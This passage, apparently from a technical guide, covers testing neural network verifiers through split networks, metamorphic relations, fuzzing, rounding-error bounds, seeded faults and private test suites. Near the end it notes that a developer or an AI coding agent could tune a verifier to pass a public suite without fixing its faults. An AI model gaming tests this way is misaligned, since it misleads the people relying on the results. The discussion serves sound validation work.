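| MNIST FC (digit classifiers) | 41 | 11.61 | 5.39 | 6.49 | 5.59 |
| Oval21 (convolutional) | 86 | 1.99 | 8.83 | not run | not run |
| SRI ResNet (residual) | 67 | 6.23 | 3.94 | not run | not run |

A few very large slowdowns dominate some of these averages. For α,β-CROWN on the digit classifiers, the median slowdown was only 0.10, while the maximum was 148.78. Splitting barely affected the many original instances that took little longer than the verifier's start-up time.

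To separate difficulty from size, Li and Nguyen built control networks with the same number of extra neurons but no added instability. The extra size accounted for almost none of the slowdown on the digit classifiers, but about half of it for α,β-CROWN on the residual networks.

The split instances also showed differences between the four verifiers, which had all solved the 41 original digit instances. On the split versions, NeuralSAT had no timeouts, nnenum had one, α,β-CROWN had three and Marabou had 13. On the two larger benchmarks, α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT timed out on 55 split instances, and only seven of these were solved with a 20-minute limit.

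No verifier contradicted its own verdict on the original network. But nnenum crashed on some split instances although it solved both the original and the control, which suggests a bug that ordinary benchmarks had not exposed.

### An inherited label is only as good as the original

Li and Nguyen prove that a split network computes the same function as the original, so both instances have the same correct verdict. That verdict is ground truth only if someone established it independently for the original. In their experiment, the originals were ordinary benchmark instances that verifiers had solved, so if the verdict for an original was wrong, the expected verdict for each of its split versions would be wrong too.

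ReluSplitter is therefore most useful for validation when the tester applies it to instances whose answers are already certain. With a SoundnessBench network, the planted point x_c remains a counterexample after the split. The split doesn't change the function, so the gradients also stay the same almost everywhere, and a gradient-based attack should find x_c no more easily than before. A tester can produce many versions of a network by choosing different neurons and values of τ, but these versions are not independent tests.

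The proof of equivalence also assumes exact arithmetic. The tool's random scaling factors can introduce small rounding differences, so the tester should replay known counterexamples on the new network. Manino and colleagues did this when they translated competition networks into C code, and they had to drop two of 208 violated instances because no known counterexample worked after translation. They had no equivalent check for instances that were supposed to hold, so they had to trust the verifiers' original verdicts.

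### Checking verdicts against each other

Metamorphic testing can detect some errors even when nobody knows the right answer. It runs a program on related inputs and checks whether the results are consistent. For example, if a verifier proves robustness for ε = 0.02, the property must also hold for ε = 0.01, because the smaller input box lies inside the larger one. A valid counterexample at 0.01 would show that the proof at 0.02 was wrong.

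Several relations of this kind would target faults described earlier:

| Relation | Contradictory verdicts | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller ε cannot add counterexamples | UNSAT for the larger ε, SAT for the smaller | Broken proof code that runs only when the attack fails |
| A property that holds on a region holds on every part of it | UNSAT for the region, SAT for one half | Splitting code that loses a case |
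| Robustness against all rival classes includes each single rival | UNSAT for all rivals together, SAT for one | The overwritten result in the "or" bug |
| Average pooling without padding equals a convolution with equal weights | UNSAT with pooling, SAT with convolution | The stride bug in auto_LiRPA |
| A split network computes the same function as the original | UNSAT for one, SAT for the other | Wrong bounds on unstable neurons |

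The tester can resolve each contradiction by replaying the reported counterexample on the instance with the UNSAT verdict. If the counterexample violates the property there too, the UNSAT verdict is wrong. A timeout or "unknown" result on either instance does not count as a contradiction.

These checks cannot catch an error that affects all the related instances in the same way. The faulty toy verifier examined only nine-tenths of the region. With its attack off and the constant at −0.05, it would return UNSAT for every ε up to about 1.05, although the true limit is 0.95. Those verdicts are consistent with one another. With the attack on, the verifier could find the counterexample s = −0.96 at ε = 0.96 from one starting point, then miss every counterexample at ε = 1 from another and return a false UNSAT. The contradiction between these verdicts would reveal the fault. A program that always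 answered UNSAT would also pass every check in the table.

### Fuzzing, and the precedent of SMT solvers

Fuzzing automates the search for bugs by generating large numbers of test inputs, often by changing existing ones. Little has been published on fuzzing neural network verifiers. *DeepGalaxy* (2022) changes both the network and the specification, including ε, and compares the verdicts of several verifiers. It led to five bug reports, of which developers confirmed two and fixed one. Because it relies on disagreement between verifiers, it would miss an error they share.

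Research on SMT solvers, which decide whether formulas about numbers, text and other data can be satisfied, is more advanced. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) presents STORM, a fuzzer that generates formulas that are satisfiable by construction. STORM takes an existing formula, assigns a value to every variable, and works out which parts are true under that assignment. It then combines the parts into new conditions and negates any that are false.

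Suppose the original formula contains x > 3 and x < 5, and STORM assigns x = 7, which makes the first part true and the second false. STORM could then require "x > 3 and not x < 5", as well as the negation of "x > 3 and x < 5". Both are true at x = 7, so a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" must be wrong.

Mansur and colleagues tested seven mature solvers and found 29 previously unknown bugs of this kind in three of them. One had long existed in a part of the solver Z3 that other fuzzers had already tested. Another appeared when the formula required "not B", "not (not A and B)" and A, but disappeared when they simplified the condition to "not B and A". This is a good reason to test a neural network verifier on several equivalent forms of a network.

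Later work on SMT solvers includes *Once4All* (2025), which uses language models to write formula generators, and *Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers* (2026), which looks for performance problems.

A tester could adapt STORM's method to networks with any operators the project has declared. The tester would build a network, run it at a point in the region, and choose a property that the point violates. For example, if the margin at that point is 0.37, the property "the margin is always above 0.38" must be false. This method needs no training and would work for the padded pooling and convolutions that SAT ReLU leaves out, but the tests would mainly be useful with the attack turned off.

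Semantic fusion, another technique for testing SMT solvers, merges two formulas that are both satisfiable or both unsatisfiable into a new one with the same status. Two networks can be merged in a similar way. If they have separate inputs and margins p and q, one more ReLU computes the smaller margin as p − ReLU(p − q). With p = 0.3 and q = −0.05, this gives 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05. The combined property holds exactly when both original properties hold, so the tester can derive its verdict from the two known ones, but the verifier has to analyze both networks at once.

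## Setting the expected verdict when arithmetic is rounded

Many of the labels so far rely on proofs that assume exact arithmetic, such as the proof of the guaranteed margin in the paired-bias networks. A deployed network rounds almost every number it computes, so its output can differ from the one in the proof. The tester has to decide which arithmetic a label refers to and check that rounding cannot reverse the label.

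### One network, several correct answers

A 32-bit floating-point number stores 24 significant binary digits. Just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), that is enough only for even whole numbers. Suppose that a network's margin at some input is the sum of four terms:

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 0.5

| Arithmetic | Order of addition | Margin | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Any | 0.5 | Holds |
| 64-bit | Any | 0.5 | Holds |
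| 32-bit, machine A | Left to right | −0.5 | Violated |
| 32-bit, machine B | The two large terms first | 0.5 | Holds |

On machine A, adding 1 to the large number has no effect, because 16,777,217 rounds back to 16,777,216. Each row gives the correct answer for a different computation. Software libraries choose the order of addition for speed. On parallel hardware, the order can also differ between runs (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021, *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*).

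When a project uses a proof as evidence, the proof needs to hold on the machine that will run the network. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic helps only if rounding on that machine is too small to change the answer.

### How large the rounding error can be

A single 32-bit addition or multiplication changes its result by a factor of at most 1 ± u, where u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Most of the arithmetic in a network consists of sums of products, i.e. weights times inputs. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses the standard bound for a sum of n products:

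|computed − exact| ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × Σ |wⱼxⱼ|

A further term for numbers extremely close to zero is negligible here. Each product is rounded once and then goes through at most n − 1 rounded additions, so at most n roundings affect it. The bound depends on the absolute values because large positive and negative terms can cancel in the sum while their rounding errors remain. It holds for every order of addition. For the four-term margin above, it allows an error of up to 8, far more than the exact margin of 0.5.

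For n = 1,000, the factor is about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Even if the absolute values of the terms add up to only 1, the worst-case error is about 60 times a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Errors usually partly cancel, so the actual error tends to be much smaller, but a label that has to be right on every machine must allow for the worst case.

At a planted counterexample in SoundnessBench, the wrong class's score may exceed the correct class's by only about 0.01. Suppose each score is a sum of 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 50. Rounding can then change each score by up to 0.003 and the difference between them by up to 0.006. The wrong class still leads by between 0.004 and 0.016, so the counterexample is valid in any order of addition. If the absolute values added up to 100, the difference could be off by 0.012, and some machine might classify the point correctly.

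Errors from earlier layers come on top of this. Murray tracks them with the recurrence

D_ℓ = α_ℓ D_{ℓ−1} + β_ℓ,

where D_ℓ is the largest possible distance between the rounded and exact outputs of layer ℓ, α_ℓ is how much the layer can magnify an error it receives, and β_ℓ is the rounding error it adds. If the inputs to the final layer can be off by 0.0001 and the layer can magnify that 20 times, the margin can be off by another 0.002. The total of 0.008 is still less than 0.01, so the label is safe.

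The same calculation applies to the input-corner networks, some of which have slopes of up to a million. With two inputs between −1 and 1 and weights of a million, the absolute terms can add up to two million. The error bound for one neuron is then 0.24, so a guaranteed margin of 0.1 would not be enough.

Murray's bound assumes that no number overflows and that the activation function involves no rounding, though tanh and sigmoid, unlike ReLU, do involve rounding. It also assumes the software computes ordinary sums of products, but some GPU libraries speed up convolutions with the Winograd algorithm, which rearranges the calculation and tends to produce larger errors.

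### Rounding inside the verifier

Zombori and colleagues showed that a verifier's own rounding can hide a large violation. They built a small network in which one neuron computes ω − ω + 1 whenever the input is below 0.5. The correct result is 1, which changes the label. But for ω = 2⁵⁴, even 64-bit arithmetic cannot represent ω + 1, so a program that adds 1 to ω before subtracting ω gets 0.

MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver, was tested on this network with 8,500 combinations of ω and a second parameter, using each of three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK). It returned UNSAT every time, although the property was always violated. The deployed network adds the constant 1 last, so its result agrees with exact arithmetic and only the verifier is wrong.

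The neuron then served as a hidden switch in a classifier of handwritten digits. The switch changes the predicted digit when the top left pixel exceeds 0.05. Since each pixel could change by 0.1, every test image had a counterexample, but MIPVerify found counterexamples for only 4.38% of the images, the same figure as without the switch. Among the other verifiers, nnenum wrongly declared 180 of 980 images safe, and Neurify wrongly declared all 1,000 images in its test safe.

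Zombori and colleagues propose a simple defence: changing every weight by a random amount of up to a billionth of its size, so that the two large weights no longer cancel exactly. This permanently disables the switch in about half of the altered networks and makes it much easier to detect in the rest. In one network where the switch still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the images. A tester can also run a verifier on both the original network and an altered copy. If the verifier returns UNSAT for the original and SAT with a valid counterexample for the copy, and that counterexample also works on the original, rounding is the likely cause of the incorrect UNSAT.

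### Rounding in the deployed network

Jia and Rinard attacked MIPVerify without designing special weights. They trained one network on handwritten digits and one on small colour photographs, and took 32 images from each set that the verifier had proved robust. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just prove it robust; reducing the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ or less made the proof fail. They then used the verifier to find an input with almost the lowest margin in the region around each darkened image, and randomly changed its pixels by about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

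They tested the results with five PyTorch implementations of convolution, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified input inside the region. They found one in 32 of the 64 cases for the Winograd implementation and in 50 of the 256 cases for the other four combined. Winograd's first-layer outputs differed from those of a reference implementation by up to nearly 10⁻³, compared with less than 10⁻⁶ for the others.

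These cases show that the correct answer for an instance this close to the boundary can differ across five versions of the same library. Because MIPVerify's solver also rounds, they do not show whether MIPVerify was wrong about the exact network.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier with looser bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones. Its loose bounds kept it from wrongly proving robustness on this network, but Jia and Rinard designed another network on which it did so for all five implementations. They also warn against proving a property for ε = 0.1 and then claiming it only for 0.09999. A fixed safety margin like this is unreliable because the size of the error depends on the network, and a designer can enlarge it, for instance by multiplying all scores by ten million. The tester therefore has to calculate a margin for each network.

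Murray's experiments help show when rounding matters in practice. They used a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions, so its own rounding could not cause a wrong result. For three ordinary image classifiers, an attack found no counterexample to any certified test image at the usual radii. Counterexamples existed at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter in most applications.

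Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But rounding errors grew about a millionfold, and the attack found counterexamples for 24 of the 9,549 certified images. A similar change to the colour-photograph classifier produced counterexamples for 370 images, or 7.9% of those certified.

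Rounding rarely changes the answer for an ordinary trained network, except very close to the boundary. But many networks in a validation suite have unusually narrow margins or steep slopes.

### Why a bound on the exact output is not enough

If a verifier rounds outward, with every lower bound rounded down and every upper bound rounded up, the resulting range always contains the exact output. Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this range can still miss the output of the deployed network. They use "theoretical soundness" for the guarantee that the range contains the exact output, and "practical soundness" for the guarantee that it contains the deployed network's output.

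For the four-term margin, a verifier that adds the two large terms first, or uses 64-bit numbers, gets exactly [0.5, 0.5] with outward rounding. It correctly concludes that the exact network has the property, but machine A outputs −0.5. If the verifier adds the terms from left to right in 32-bit numbers, like machine A, it gets [−0.5, 1.5], which includes machine A's answer. Outward rounding therefore covers the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision and order as the deployed network, but otherwise it may not.

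Szász and colleagues attacked verifiers with networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in a particular environment. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. A tester who includes such a network has to give a separate expected verdict for each environment, because no single label is correct for all of them.

The two older attacks used software from 2020 and 2021, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current versions. Some of the tools that Jia and Rinard found missing now exist. One is SCIP's exact mode, which would avoid the ω error but cannot show what machine A will output. But verifiers still commonly assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum and NNV among those that do.

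### What "floating-point soundness" covers

PyRAT's developers say their verifier accounts for rounding. In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), they described it as sound for floating-point computation when it runs on a CPU. In the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, they claimed "floating-point soundness" without that condition and said that PyRAT uses GPUs for larger ReLU networks.

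The tool's own paper, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024), is more precise. It explains that PyRAT rounds outward so that its ranges contain the result of exact arithmetic. This sound mode does not run on graphics processors, and users can turn it off to save time. PyRAT's claim is therefore theoretical soundness, which should prevent errors like the one with ω but does not cover a network that runs on machine A. A project that relies on the claim should confirm that the sound mode was on, and it still needs an error bound for its own machine.

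ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, has a mode that covers 32-bit execution, but using it can greatly reduce the number of images ERAN proves robust. Murray measured the share of test images that were both correctly classified and proved robust. With this mode, the share was 90.46% on the digit classifier, compared with 97.09% when ERAN ignored rounding in the network, and at most 0.02% on four other image classifiers. ERAN's rounding guarantee also doesn't automatically extend to tools it is combined with. When Zombori and colleagues ran its DeepPoly method with a mixed-integer solver, the combination wrongly declared 33 of 980 images safe.

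Murray's own certifier adds one error term to the final margin and loses much less. Its result fell from 95.40% to 95.31% on the digit classifier and from 35.95% to 27.52% on colour photographs. It limits the Euclidean length of input changes, and a large enough limit covers a whole box. For the camera classifier, with 1,024 pixels and ε = 2/255, that limit would be 32 × 2/255, or about 0.25. But the program currently accepts only fully connected ReLU networks, so it could not check the camera classifier directly.

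Another approach is to use verifiers for C programs, like those tested on SAT ReLU, because C code spells out every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* finds this feasible in principle, but existing tools cannot yet handle large networks, and half of those tested returned a significant number of wrong verdicts.

Because these guarantees differ so much, Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations of a network their results apply to. A project should ask for this statement and compare it with the runtime the project uses.

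### A procedure for labelling instances

The tester can set the expected verdict in five steps:

1. **Fix the numbers.** The instance file should give the weights and each pixel's limits as 32-bit numbers. A value like 2/255 has no exact binary form, so two programs that calculate the limits themselves may get slightly different regions. A planted counterexample must also be a list of 32-bit numbers, because the deployed network cannot receive anything else.
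2. **Evaluate the planted point exactly.** Every stored weight is a fraction, and convolution, ReLU and average pooling need only basic arithmetic and comparisons. A short program can therefore calculate the exact margin. For tanh, sigmoid or attention, the tester should use high precision and bound the remaining error.
3. **Run the point on the target system.** This run should use the project's own processor, libraries, batch size and number of threads. If the order of addition can vary, the tester should repeat it many times.
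4. **Calculate the error bound E for the margin.** For a planted counterexample, E only has to cover that one point. For an instance that holds, it has to cover every input in the region, because nobody can run them all.
5. **Assign the label.** The instance is violated if the exact margin at the planted point is below −E. It holds if the proven minimum margin is above E. Anything else is a near-boundary instance.

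If the target system always performs the same operations in the same order, step 3 alone shows whether a planted counterexample is valid on that system. The error bound makes the label valid on other machines that meet the bound's assumptions. Step 3 alone is not enough to confirm the label of an instance whose property holds.

With each label, the tester should record the precision, processor, library versions and convolution algorithm, and whether the runtime replaces extremely small numbers with zero. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and offers no supported way to turn it off. The effect is normally tiny, and a slightly larger error bound covers it.

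### How to score near-boundary instances

| Class | Condition | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Violated | Exact margin at a known point is below −E | Valid SAT passes; "unknown" is undecided; UNSAT fails |
| Holds | Proven minimum margin is above E | UNSAT passes; "unknown" is undecided; SAT fails |
| Near-boundary | Neither of the above | "Unknown" passes; SAT passes if a replay confirms it; UNSAT fails if a known input breaks the property, either exactly or on the target system |

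If a verifier returns UNSAT on a near-boundary instance and no input is known to break the property, the tester should record the verdict but not count it as correct, because a proof that is valid for the exact network may not hold for the deployed one. The tester should accept "unknown", since a careful verifier may be unable to decide such an instance, but should leave it out of the count of correct verdicts, as with timeouts.

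Whether an instance is near-boundary depends on its margin relative to E. In the network with ω, the wrong class leads by 1, but E is larger, so the instance is near-boundary. UNSAT is still wrong, because exact evaluation shows a violation. The toy network at 0.999 times its exact radius is not near-boundary, because its margin, though only 0.00095, is thousands of times the possible rounding error. It therefore keeps the label "holds", and SAT is wrong.

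If an instance is labelled as holding but a counterexample violates the property when run on the target system, the runtime may be using an algorithm, such as Winograd convolution, that the error bound does not cover.

Labels also need rechecking whenever the project changes its precision. In 16-bit arithmetic, u is 2⁻¹¹, and the error bound for a sum of 1,000 products rises to 63% of the sum of the terms' absolute values. Almost every instance would then be near-boundary. Hardware that multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds the products in 32-bit precision would have a smaller error bound, though it needs its own error analysis.

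Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding the problem by restricting the numbers a network can use. If a layer's inputs and weights are all multiples of 1/16, every exact sum is a multiple of 1/256. If the computed sum is off by less than 1/512, rounding it to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact sum. If the deployed network does this in every layer, its answers match those of exact arithmetic, so one label is enough.

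## Measuring which faults the test suite would catch

A faulty verifier can pass a suite whose labels are all correct if none of the instances triggers the fault. To find out how likely this is, a tester can deliberately add a bug to a verifier (called seeding a fault) and run the suite on the altered program. If every verdict is still acceptable, the suite would probably miss a real bug of the same kind and size.

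### Two seeded faults

Zhou and colleagues did this with SoundnessBench. They altered α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, both set to split the input region, in two ways.

One fault makes every range too narrow. It reduces ε to (1 − α)ε and moves both ends of each neuron's range towards h, the neuron's value at the unperturbed input x₀:

[l, u] → [l + α(h − l), u + α(h − u)]

With α = 0.2, the range of a neuron with value 1 at x₀ shrinks from [−1, 5] to [−0.6, 4.2]. With the other fault, in each round of branch and bound, the verifier discards a random share β of the new subproblems without examining them.

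The experiment used four networks with one convolutional layer, which have 36 hidden counterexamples between them. A binary search found the smallest α and β at which the altered verifier returned a false UNSAT on at least one planted instance, and on all of them. In each cell below, the first figure is for α,β-CROWN and the second for NeuralSAT:

| Network | α, at least one | α, all | β, at least one | β, all |
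|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.2, 25 inputs | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.62 / 0.33 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.42 |
| ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.44 / 0.46 |
| ε = 0.5, 25 inputs | 0.27 / 0.26 | 0.55 / 0.31 | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.41 |
| ε = 0.5, 75 inputs | 0.36 / 0.35 | 0.39 / 0.38 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.46 / 0.44 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is effective, and it did expose both faults once they were large enough, but the thresholds are high. On these networks, a verifier that checked a box only four-fifths as wide as the input region in every direction would have passed. With 25 inputs, that box has only 0.4% of the region's volume. A verifier that discarded a third of its subproblems would also have passed, as would one with the toy verifier's fault, which corresponds to shrinking the input region with α = 0.1.

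The other 22 networks may be more sensitive. The binary search also assumes that a larger fault is always at least as easy to detect as a smaller one, which random discarding does not guarantee.

### How a timeout can hide a fault

Every planted counterexample lies at least 0.98ε from x₀ in each coordinate, so any α above 0.02 excludes it from the region that the altered verifier searches. For α between 0.02 and the thresholds in the table, that region probably contained no counterexample, yet the verifier did not return UNSAT.

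It probably ran out of time. This is an inference, because the published results do not include the altered verifiers' other answers, but proofs on these networks are hard even without a seeded fault. Without one, both verifiers left all 36 planted instances undecided after 100 seconds when they split the input region, and each proved only 14 of the 40 regular instances on the same networks.

The thresholds for β also fit this explanation. Suppose each split turns one subproblem into two. After discarding, the verifier keeps 2(1 − β) of them on average. With β = 0.3 it keeps 1.4, so the list of open subproblems grows unless the verifier can prove more than 28% of those it keeps. With β = 0.45 it keeps 1.1, and proving one in ten is enough to shrink the list. At β = 0.5 the list stops growing even without proofs. All the measured thresholds lie slightly below 0.5, as one would expect if the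 verifier could finish only when most of the subproblems it removed from the list were discarded rather than proved.

Even a much smaller β makes the search unsound. With β = 0.1, the subproblem that contains the planted point has a 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, chance of surviving 30 splits. The verifier has almost certainly lost the counterexample by then, but it times out before it can return the false UNSAT.

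If this explanation is right, a suite needs violated instances that a faulty verifier could finish "proving". The toy network with the constant −0.05 is one, because its proof is so short that any shrinkage of more than 5% produces a false UNSAT. A small network with a known exact radius r* can reveal even smaller shrinkage. If the tester sets ε to 1.01r*, a verifier that shrinks the region by 2% examines only about 0.99r*, where the property holds. The tester can check in advance whether the instance would expose this fault by running the unaltered verifier at 0.99r*. If that run times out, the faulty verifier would probably time out too.

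Runs that time out can also reveal faults if the verifier exports its intermediate results. Ladner and colleagues describe how ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, compares neuron values from sampled runs with the ranges it has computed. A value outside its range proves that the range is wrong, even if the verifier never reaches a verdict. On a planted instance, the tester can use x_c as the sample. With α = 0.2, x_c lies outside the altered input region, so this check would fail at once. To detect lost cases, the tester can check that the subproblem containing x_c is still open when time runs out.

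### Mutation testing

The two seeded faults affect every bound or every split, but a real bug often affects only one operator or setting. Software engineers use mutation testing to cover a wider range of bugs. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with a small change such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests on each copy, called a mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test, excluding mutants whose change cannot affect the result.

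The toy verifier is simple enough to do this by hand. Suppose it bounds ReLU(s) with straight lines, splits at s = 0 if necessary, and then evaluates the network at the worst point of any half it cannot prove. The attack is off. The only test is the toy network with the constant −0.05, so the correct verdict is SAT:

| Seeded fault | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Region shrunk to [−0.9, 0.9] | UNSAT | Caught |
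| Region shrunk to [−0.97, 0.97] | SAT | Missed |
| Upper line for ReLU(s) is s/2, not (s + 1)/2 | UNSAT | Caught |
| Half with s ≤ 0 lost | UNSAT | Caught |
| Half with s ≥ 0 lost | SAT | Missed |
| Wrong stride in pooling layers | SAT | Missed |
| Upper bound for ReLU(s) is always 1 | SAT | Harmless |

The last change makes the bound looser but keeps it sound, so it cannot cause a false verdict and doesn't count towards a soundness score. The test catches three of the other six faults, a score of 50%.

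Each missed fault shows which instance to add. Changing the constant to −0.01 would expose the 3% shrinkage, because the only counterexamples would then be below s = −0.99. A mirror image of the network, with counterexamples only near s = 1, would expose the loss of the right half. Catching the pooling fault requires a network with pooling.

For a real verifier, the tester should separately list the mutants that survived because every relevant instance timed out. Running time is also a constraint. Testing 200 mutants on 200 instances would take 46 days on one machine at 100 seconds per run, but less than a day at two seconds per run.

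Mutation testing normally requires the source code, which users of a closed-source verifier such as PyRAT may not have. They can instead imitate some faults by changing the instance. Reducing ε imitates a fault that shrinks the region, keeping only half the region imitates one that loses a case, and changing the network's stride imitates one that misreads a setting. If the verifier returns UNSAT on the changed instance, a verifier with the real fault would probably return a false UNSAT on the original. Changing the instance does not work for faults in the bound calculations or rounding.

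### Coverage by operator and parameter

Seeded faults measure sensitivity only to bugs that somebody has thought of. Coverage measures instead record which parts of the program, or which kinds of input, the tests have exercised.

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that run during the tests. Measuring it would show if a verifier's proof code had never run because an attack had solved every instance. But coverage can miss faults in code that does run. For example, auto_LiRPA had a bug that treated the stride of an average-pooling layer as equal to its kernel size. A test with a 2 × 2 window and a stride of 2 would run the faulty code and still get the right answer, so coverage would not reveal a bug like this.

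A verifier's test suite therefore also needs to cover the different operators and their parameters. In the declared range for the camera classifier, convolutions have a stride of 1 or 2 and padding of 0 or 1. If a bias (a constant added to each output) is optional, there are eight combinations. Average pooling, with and without padding, adds two more, and a suite can cover all ten.

Five kernel sizes, three strides, three padding settings and an optional bias would give 90 combinations for one operator. Testers often cover every pair of values instead, which here takes at least 15 configurations. These would include a stride that differs from the kernel size, the condition that exposes the auto_LiRPA bug.

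By this measure, SoundnessBench has clear gaps. All its convolutions have 3 × 3 kernels, its only pooling window is 3 × 3, and it has no max pooling. The version in VNN-COMP 2026 covers fewer operators. According to Ladner and colleagues, its two networks use convolutions, fully connected layers, ReLUs and reshaping, with residual connections in one, so that version could not have exposed the pooling bug.

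To test how a verifier handles an operator's setting, an instance needs an answer that depends on that setting, not just a network that contains the operator. Suppose the margin at a planted point is 0.28 before the last layer adds a bias of −0.3, which brings it to −0.02. A verifier that ignored the bias would treat the margin there as 0.28, so the instance could expose the fault. If the margin were −0.02 before a bias of −0.01, the point would be a counterexample even without the bias, so a verifier that ignored the bias could still return the right answer. The tester can check whether the answer depends on a setting by changing only that setting in a copy of the network and evaluating the copy at the planted point. A combination should count as covered only if at least one violated instance depends on it and the verifier reached a verdict on that instance.

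Formal proof can replace some of these tests. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents ProveSound, which checks the rule that a verifier uses to bound each operator. It represents all networks up to a chosen size by one symbolic network and uses an SMT solver to check whether the rule is sound for it. The size limits apply to the number of neurons in the previous layer and the number of symbolic variables the verifier uses. This covers far more cases than any list of test networks, but ProveSound only checks the rules as specified, so it would miss a bug in separate code that reads the wrong stride for a pooling layer from a file.

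### What a clean pass implies about the failure rate

Let p be the share of violated instances on which a verifier returns a false UNSAT, counting only those where it reaches a verdict. The chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n passes without a failure:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n. The bound depends heavily on what counts as an independent test:

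| Independent tests | n | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| Every planted instance in SoundnessBench | 206 | 1.4% |
| Every network in SoundnessBench | 26 | 11% |
| Every network design in SoundnessBench | 9 | 28% |
| Planted instances without pooling that α,β-CROWN decided with activation splitting | 3 | 63% |
| Number needed for a bound of 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.1% |

A verifier would have to decide all 206 instances correctly to get a bound of 1.4%, and none that Zhou and colleagues tested came close. PyRAT decided none, so its lack of errors puts no limit on p. The same problem affects verifiers for C programs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that 2LS reached 14 verdicts on 912 instances, all correct, but only two were on unsafe code. The upper bound for false claims of safety is therefore 78%. Some of the correct verdicts could also be "lucky guesses",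 according to the paper.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but instances on the same network share its weights and operators, so a bug tends to affect many of them together. For example, all 29 of Marabou 2023's false UNSAT verdicts came from three of the 26 networks. The number of networks is therefore a more realistic sample size than the number of instances. One of the 26 has no hidden counterexamples, but excluding it hardly changes the bound. Networks with the same design are not fully independent either. Rerunning an instance with the same seed does not increase the sample size.

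The bound also assumes that the tests resemble the instances the project will submit. Planted instances don't, because someone designed them to be unusual. Their narrow margins could make failures more common than in real use, but their networks are too small to trigger some bugs. The bound applies to further instances produced in the same way, and the project's failure rate could be higher or lower.

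A program can quickly generate 3,000 logic formulas to reach a larger n. But the networks built from them all have the same structure, so they may amount to far fewer independent tests. Three thousand networks with planted counterexamples and varied operators would be better evidence, but the tester would have to train each one.

The chance that a particular UNSAT is wrong depends on how many of the project's instances are violated as well as on p, so even a valid bound on p is not enough to calculate it. Suppose a verifier decides 6,000 instances, of which 5,900 hold and 100 have counterexamples that attacks miss. About one UNSAT in 4,200 is wrong if p is 1.4%, and about one in 540 if p is 11%.

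### Withholding and renewing the test cases

Another assumption is that nobody has adjusted the verifier to the tests. A developer who has the instances can run them after every change and fix failures until the verifier passes, whatever faults it has elsewhere. The formula then no longer applies. A developer acting in good faith can cause a similar effect by choosing a splitting strategy because it works well on familiar instances.

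Developers can easily tune a verifier to a public test suite. SoundnessBench includes regular instances to make the answers harder to guess, but Kaulen and colleagues report that the public description of its 2025 competition version stated that all instances were SAT. A developer could therefore have the verifier spend the whole time limit on the attack, or block UNSAT verdicts on these networks, without making the proof code any sounder.

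The 2026 version had 60 instances. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 of them and Vibecheck, a verifier from Stony Brook University, in 39. In the earlier experiments, α,β-CROWN had found at most 10 of 206. SuperSimple, which uses ordinary projected gradient descent, found none in 2026, so the counterexamples were still hard for a basic attack to find. The two leading verifiers may have better search methods, or their developers may have tuned them to this benchmark, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed. The networks also differ from the earlier ones, so the results don't show which explanation is right. Whatever the reason, a SAT verdict from the attack is little evidence about the proof code.

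Keeping test suites secret matters more when AI writes the verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second overall in 2026, was built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A coding agent can run a public suite after every change, far more often than a human team would, so passing every test in that suite is weaker evidence that the finished program is correct.

A public suite still helps developers repair bugs, as the SoundnessBench instances did for auto_LiRPA, and check whether old bugs have returned. A project can therefore keep a public set for development and a private set for validation. The tester should run the private set on machines the developer cannot access, and should withhold the networks and random seeds as well as the planted points. If a private instance exposes a bug, the developer will need that instance to make a repair, so the tester should move it to the public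 set and add a new private one.

The generator in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* can easily produce an unlimited number of new instances, whereas each SoundnessBench network takes 5,000 epochs of training. If the tester changes only the random seed, the general design is still public, so the tester should also vary the operators and the positions of the counterexamples.

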